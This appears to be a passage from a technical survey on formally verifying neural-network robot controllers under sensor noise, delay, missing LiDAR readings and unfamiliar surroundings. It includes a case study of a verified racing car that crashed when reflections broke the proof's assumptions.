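Even so, almost 4 per cent of those runs failed, and a perfect score would not prove that the model succeeds from every start. If a model succeeded from 1,550 randomly chosen starts, an engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails from fewer than about 0.2 per cent of starts chosen in the same way. CLIPPER's cruise-control proof covers every start in its initial set, but its network has only 100 neurons.

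## Which sources a set can cover and which it cannot

Before adding a source of error to a set-based proof, an engineer has to answer three questions:

1. Does the error have a limit, and what justifies it?
2. Can the engineer describe the set in a form that a verifier accepts?
3. Can the verifier decide the property at an affordable cost?

The limit may come from the sensor's design, from recordings, or from a decision about which attacks to consider. Geng and colleagues criticise an earlier Hamilton-Jacobi study of camera-based controllers for using a hand-picked noise limit. A calculation with such a limit is still correct for errors within it, but nothing shows that the real camera's errors stay within it.

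Verifiers accept only certain forms of problem. The method in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, for example, requires a fully connected ReLU network that reads the state x directly, so it has no separate input for sensor noise. An engineer can still include the noise by adding the sensor error v to the state. Each new value of v then enters the system as a disturbance, and an extra first layer computes x + v.

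Hamilton-Jacobi analysis has a similar difficulty with a constant bias. Lew and Pavone point out that the analysis cannot handle an unknown constant that has the same value at every step. Adding the bias to the state solves this, but with 100 grid points per coordinate, each added bias makes the grid 100 times larger.

A set can meet the other two conditions and still be unusable because verifying a network over it takes too much computation. For example, a union of boxes describes an adversarial patch exactly, but no verifier can bound the outputs of a robot model with seven billion parameters over those boxes.

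| Source | Set | Ground for the bound | Resulting guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise | Box or zonotope, with a new error at every step | Sensor design, or calibration plus a margin | Holds for every run whose errors stay within the limits |
| Gaussian noise | Box cut off at a multiple of σ | The distribution and the number of readings | Holds with a stated probability per run |
| Bias | One extra state that never changes | Calibration before the run | Holds for every bias in the range, if there is no drift |
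| Missing readings | One case for each pattern of gaps | A limit on how many readings are missing | Holds for every pattern within the limit |
| Delay | State extended by past states | A maximum age that the software enforces | Holds for every delay up to the maximum |
| Starting state | Box or polytope, often split into cells | Starting procedure or first measurement | Holds for every start in the set |
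| Lighting | Range of sun altitudes fed to a perception surrogate | Permitted operating hours | Holds for every image the surrogate can produce |
| Small perturbation | Norm ball | Assumption about the attacker | Holds for every change within the radius |
| Patch | One box for each position | Assumed maximum size in the image | Holds for every patch up to that size, if the network is small enough to verify |
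| Spoofed signal | One box for each choice of false sensors | Assumed number of sensors under attack | Limits the error if enough correct sensors remain |
| Unfamiliar object | None | None | None |

### Delay

A network always receives an observation from the recent past, because recording, sending and processing it take time. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in 50 milliseconds and 30 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, so the observed position is off by that distance when the command reaches the motors.

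*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) measures the delay from image capture to the motors on a miniature car. The car sends camera images over Wi-Fi to a computer, which runs the network and sends commands back. Over 528 images, the delay ranged from 35 to 308 milliseconds, with a median of 59.5. The network typically took 2.5 milliseconds, and the wireless link caused the longest delays.

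These figures leave out part of the camera's delay. When the camera filmed a millisecond clock on a screen, the images appeared to take 65 milliseconds to reach the computer, compared with 27 according to their timestamps. The screen caused some of the difference, so the true delay may be up to about 37 milliseconds longer than the delay calculated from the timestamps.

The car drove at only 0.15 metres per second, so it travelled less than 5 centimetres even in the longest delay, and none of its 12 sessions ended in a collision. At 2 metres per second, it would have travelled 62 centimetres in the same time. When Couto and colleagues added a 300-millisecond delay to a simulation of the car, it still completed all four routes, but on the most sensitive one its average distance from the intended path rose from 2.5 to more than 11 centimetres.

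The harm from a delay depends on how far things move during it. In *Alpha* (2026), a robot arm picked up a block in all 15 trials using a position reading half a second old. The block had moved 2.5 centimetres, and the gripper could tolerate about 3.5 centimetres. A different arm, in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), worked smoothly with a total delay of 40 milliseconds. When the researchers raised the network's share of the delay from 5 to 60 milliseconds, the arm's movements became jerky and its performance fell substantially.

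Delay affects large robot models in another way, because they plan several movements at once. In *Homeward* (2026), the success rates of such models fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on observations a quarter of a second old, because their plans repeated movements the robot had already made. Pausing the robot while the model computes avoids the repetition, but it wastes time when the target is moving. In one task in *VLALagBench* (2026), the target moved at 0.1 metres per second and each computation took 0.2 seconds. Letting the robot keep moving instead of pausing raised one model's success rate from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent.

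### Adding past states to the analysis

If the delay is exactly d steps, the network's observation is y(t) = C x(t−d) + v(t). The next state then depends on an old state as well as the current one, so the program stores the recent states together in one longer list:

z(t) = (x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−d))

At each step, the equation of motion supplies a new first entry, the others move back one place, and the oldest drops out. The next list depends only on the current list and the new errors, so the usual methods for computing reachable sets apply to z. *Asynchronous discrete dynamical systems* (2019) describes this way of removing a delay as well known. The initial set must also include the past states, which all equal x(0) if the robot has been standing still.

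With a delay of one step, the robot on the track follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5(x(t−1) + v(t)) + w(t).

The exact width of its reachable set now settles at 0.233 instead of 0.14. A simpler program could keep the original state and treat the outdated position as an additional sensor error. In the long run, the robot moves at most 0.093 in one step, so 0.093 is the smallest sound bound on that error. The resulting width is 0.327, which is larger than the exact width because the program does not track how the old and current positions are related.

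With a delay of three steps, the robot overshoots the mark by more each time, and the reachable set grows without limit even though the network and the noise are unchanged. A proof that ignores the delay can therefore be wrong about whether the robot is stable.

Analysing longer lists takes more computation. A drone with six state variables, 50-millisecond steps and a 150-millisecond delay needs 24 coordinates. For linear systems with delayed commands, *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) avoids most of this growth. It uses the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect to predict the state when the next command takes effect. It then analyses that predicted state, which has only the original number of coordinates. Nonlinear systems are harder, and according to *A Data-Driven Krasovskii-Based Approach for Safety Controller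 Design* (2026), safety analysis for those with delays and unknown equations of motion remains relatively unexplored.

A real delay also varies. If it lies between one and three steps, the program has to let the network read any of three stored states at each step and enclose all the results in one set. Later delays can exceed the longest one recorded, but the software can enforce a limit by checking each image's timestamp and stopping the robot if the image is too old. The proof then has to cover the stop as well.

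A robot can also correct part of the error caused by a delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that extrapolation removes the error completely if the state changes at a known constant rate, but nothing can recover disturbances that occur during the delay. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, extrapolation removes an error of 20 centimetres. A gust that accelerates the robot by up to 1 metre per second squared during that time adds an unknown error of up to half a centimetre.

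### Missing and false readings

A network needs a number for every input, so when a reading is missing, the robot's software has to fill the gap.

When a reading is missing, the software can repeat the last one. Each further missing reading makes the input one step older, so the analysis for delays applies if the number of consecutive missing readings is limited. There is no such limit if each reading has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost, but in an hour with ten readings a second, the chance of losing seven or more in a row is only about 0.3 per cent. Real losses often come in clusters, which makes long gaps more likely. On Couto and colleagues' car, the longest gap between images was 1.04 seconds, although the computer normally processed more than seven images a second.

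Another option is to estimate the missing value. *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the system to estimate both lost sensor readings and lost commands. A set-based proof would then need a bound on the model's error.

Some sensors report a fixed value when a reading is missing. A LiDAR ray that reflects off a metal surface may never return, and the scanner then reports its maximum range. If the maximum is 5 metres, a wall 1 metre away appears to be 5 metres away. A box that contains both values also contains every distance in between. If any ray may fail, the box has to be that large for every ray, so it contains scans of almost any room.

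A union of smaller sets is more accurate but can be enormous. If up to five of 21 rays may be missing, there are 27,896 patterns to check at every step. With 1,081 rays, there are about 12 trillion ways to lose exactly five. Knowing more about the fault can greatly reduce the number of patterns. If the five missing rays are always adjacent, a 21-ray scan has only 17.

False readings need even larger sets, because, like spoofed signals, they may have any value in the sensor's range.

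### A verified racing car that crashed

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, compared proofs with real drives. A one-tenth-scale racing car had to get around a right-angled corner in a hallway at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Its network received LiDAR distances and returned a steering angle. They set out to prove that the car stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide.

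The verifier could handle only about 40 of the scanner's 1,081 rays. Analyzing the network took roughly a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest was spent on the geometry, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the program has to follow both possibilities.

The researchers trained 12 networks that used 21 rays. The verifier proved seven of them safe and ran out of time or crashed on the other five. The car then drove ten times with each network in a real hallway of the same dimensions, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then without the covers.

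| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the unmodified hallway, one of the verified networks had no safe runs out of ten and another had two. The proofs assumed that every LiDAR ray returns the distance to the nearest wall, and reflections broke that assumption. Crashes still occurred with the reflective surfaces covered, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute them to the few LiDAR faults that remained.

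They conclude that the proofs correlate strongly with safe driving when no reflections occur. The table gives little support for this, because the unverified networks did about as well as the verified ones when the surfaces were covered. The comparison also cannot show that the proofs were useless, because a network may be safe even if its proof fails.

The training method was a much better predictor of safety. In the unmodified hallway, the six networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and the six trained with the older DDPG algorithm were safe in 22 of 60. There was some sign of the difference during verification, because the verifier had to cut the starting strip into slices of 0.2 centimetres for the two fragile verified networks, while slices of 0.5 centimetres were enough for the other five.

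Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the fault in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. With those rays missing, the network that had no safe runs in the unmodified hallway was safe in 24 per cent of simulated runs, and two of the TD3 networks were safe in 75 and 83 per cent. They could not train a network that withstood the fault.

### Later work on the racing car

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, added the reflections to the model. An ordinary generative network is unsuitable for this because its output changes continuously, so between 1 metre and 5 it passes through distances that the real scanner never reports. Waite and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 115 recorded drives to predict which rays fail at each position, and set those rays to the maximum range. They also trained a second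 network, a denoiser, to restore the missing distances before the scan reaches the controller.

With both networks in the loop, they proved that the car gets around the corner safely from any starting position in a strip 20 centimetres wide. The program split the problem into 8,236 parts, which took about three hours each on average.

This proof covers the failures that its classifier predicts, and that classifier got every ray right in only 87 per cent of the recorded scans. For some scans, the steering command differed from the one for the real scan by the full 30-degree range, although the average difference was small. The model also overestimated the safety of the worst of four controllers, which crashed in every real run but was safe in 29 per cent of the simulated ones. Waite and colleagues used all the recordings for training, so none were left for an independent test.

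For a similar car, Geng and colleagues later used the statistical error limits described in the section on cameras, so they did not have to predict individual rays.

### Unfamiliar objects and changed surroundings

An analysis can cover changes in the surroundings if an engineer can name them in advance. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses a taxiing aircraft for 20 steps in bright light and 20 steps in the dark, then combines the results to cover changes between the two.

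Nobody can list every object that a robot might meet. The set of all possible images would include images of every such object, but it would also include images on which any useful network fails, so no proof over that set could succeed. A proof over a smaller set covers the next object only if images of that object belong to the set, and a collection of past objects gives no reason to believe that they do.

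An engineer can sometimes bound an object's physical properties instead of its appearance. Suppose every obstacle taller than 20 centimetres returns at least ten laser points and moves at no more than 2 metres per second. The robot can then avoid any group of ten or more points without recognising the object, and the analysis needs only a set of positions and speeds. The assumption fails for a glass door or a hole in the floor.

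### What a runtime check can detect

Some assumptions are easy to check while the robot is running. The software can read an image's timestamp, count the missing rays, calculate the sun's altitude from the time and place, and compare each reading with the range that the previous state allows. If one of these checks fails, the proof no longer applies.

The proof may not apply even if the checks pass, because the robot doesn't know the true state. Suppose a perception network estimates that an obstacle is 20 metres away when it is really 12. If the estimate shrinks at the expected rate as the robot approaches, it passes every comparison with earlier readings. Only an independent measurement of the distance could expose the error.

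For images, engineers often use a detector that measures how much an input differs from the training data. Lin, Dutta and colleagues object in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. They trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the motion differed greatly from the training runs, but the network still kept the pole upright. They also note that the field has no clear definition of an unfamiliar input.

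Such a detector can therefore raise many needless alarms. If it wrongly flags one image in 1,000 and the camera takes ten a second, the robot stops about every 100 seconds. It can also miss real dangers, such as a thin cable across the robot's path, which changes very few pixels.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues predict the danger directly. Their monitor forecasts how close the robot will come to violating a safety rule and puts an interval around the forecast. After each forecast, it updates the risk level δ(t) that determines the interval's width:

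δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t))

Here δ is the target share of misses, γ sets the size of each adjustment, and e(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δ(t), which widens the next interval.

The share of misses approaches the target over time even if conditions change unexpectedly, but this guarantee covers only the long-run average. With a target of 5 per cent, a starting value of 5 per cent and a γ of 0.01, the share could still be almost 15 per cent after 1,000 forecasts, and the misses could all occur in the most dangerous seconds. The monitor also relies on error-free knowledge of the map, the robot's state and the obstacles, so it can respond to unfamiliar motion but not to an obstacle that the perception network has missed.

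An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something safe. Couto and colleagues' car cuts its speed command to zero when no new command has arrived for half a second, as happened during the longest gap between images. At 0.15 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 centimetres in that time, but at 2 metres per second it would travel a metre before it began to slow down. Drones have a further problem because cutting their motors makes them fall.

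### What standards ask of the input domain

The main international standard on this subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part covers formal methods, or mathematical proofs about a system. Under the standard, the developer models all the system's possible behaviours, states a requirement mathematically, and applies a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

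The standard defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of the environment. For a face-recognition camera, its examples include a face at least 40 pixels wide and high and more than 70 per cent visible. People can easily check such attributes, but a verifier needs a specification of the pixel values they permit.

A domain can be "bounded" by the standard's definition and still be far too large for a useful proof. The definition requires only a finite number of objects, so all 8-bit colour images of a given size form a bounded domain. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, that domain has 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, nearly all of which look like random noise.

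In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is to be used. It suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of that domain lie, what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator will notice when performance or input data change after deployment.

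Much of this is still in draft. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a proposed third issue of its guidance paper in June 2026.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the agency's framework for giving only limited guidance on how to turn operating assumptions into requirements for the network. For example, "daylight on a dry runway" is an operational condition, but a proof needs the set of images that a camera could record in those conditions. Akinwande and colleagues' surrogate, which takes the sun's altitude as an input, is one way to get from a condition to images, but it covers only one attribute of a simulated scene.

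### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

Every guarantee in the table depends on a condition. The overall risk of a crash has two parts:

P(crash) = P(inside) × P(crash if inside) + P(outside) × P(crash if outside)

A run is "inside" if every assumption of the proof holds throughout it. The proof rules out failure in these runs but does not change the risk of failure in runs where an assumption breaks.

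This has practical benefits even if the second part is large. If a verified robot crashes, the engineer knows that an assumption failed and can look for which one. The racing car's proofs assumed correct LiDAR distances, but the recorded scans had missing rays. Stated conditions also let different teams work on different parts of a robot. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), for instance, derives a safety guarantee for a robot's motion assuming that its map of free space is conservative, and leaves that assumption for perception research to prove. This arrangement fails if the perception team assumes in turn that the robot will move only in ways that keep its sensors accurate.

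Critics can reply that the most likely failures lie outside the set a proof assumes. Engineers train and test a network mostly on the inputs they expect, so they have already removed many of the failures inside the set before they attempt a proof. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 ends in a crash inside the set and 10 in 1,000 end in a crash outside it. A proof that rules out every crash inside the set then reduces the total only from 11 to 10. In the unmodified hallway, the seven verified networks crashed in 23 of 70 runs. If the model of the car's motion was accurate, all 23 crashes came from outside the assumed set.

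The objection is strongest when nobody has measured how often the errors leave their sets. An engineer can measure this by recording runs and checking the errors in each one. If they stay inside their sets in about 3,000 runs, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that they leave them in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, and the proof then puts the same limit on crashes.

Three thousand test drives without a crash would support the same limit without a proof. But an engineer who retrains the network has to repeat the drives, because the old ones provide little evidence about the new version. If a sensor's noise doesn't depend on how the robot drives, recordings of it remain valid and the engineer only has to repeat the proof. This advantage is smaller for perception errors, because a new network may take the robot to places where the errors are larger.
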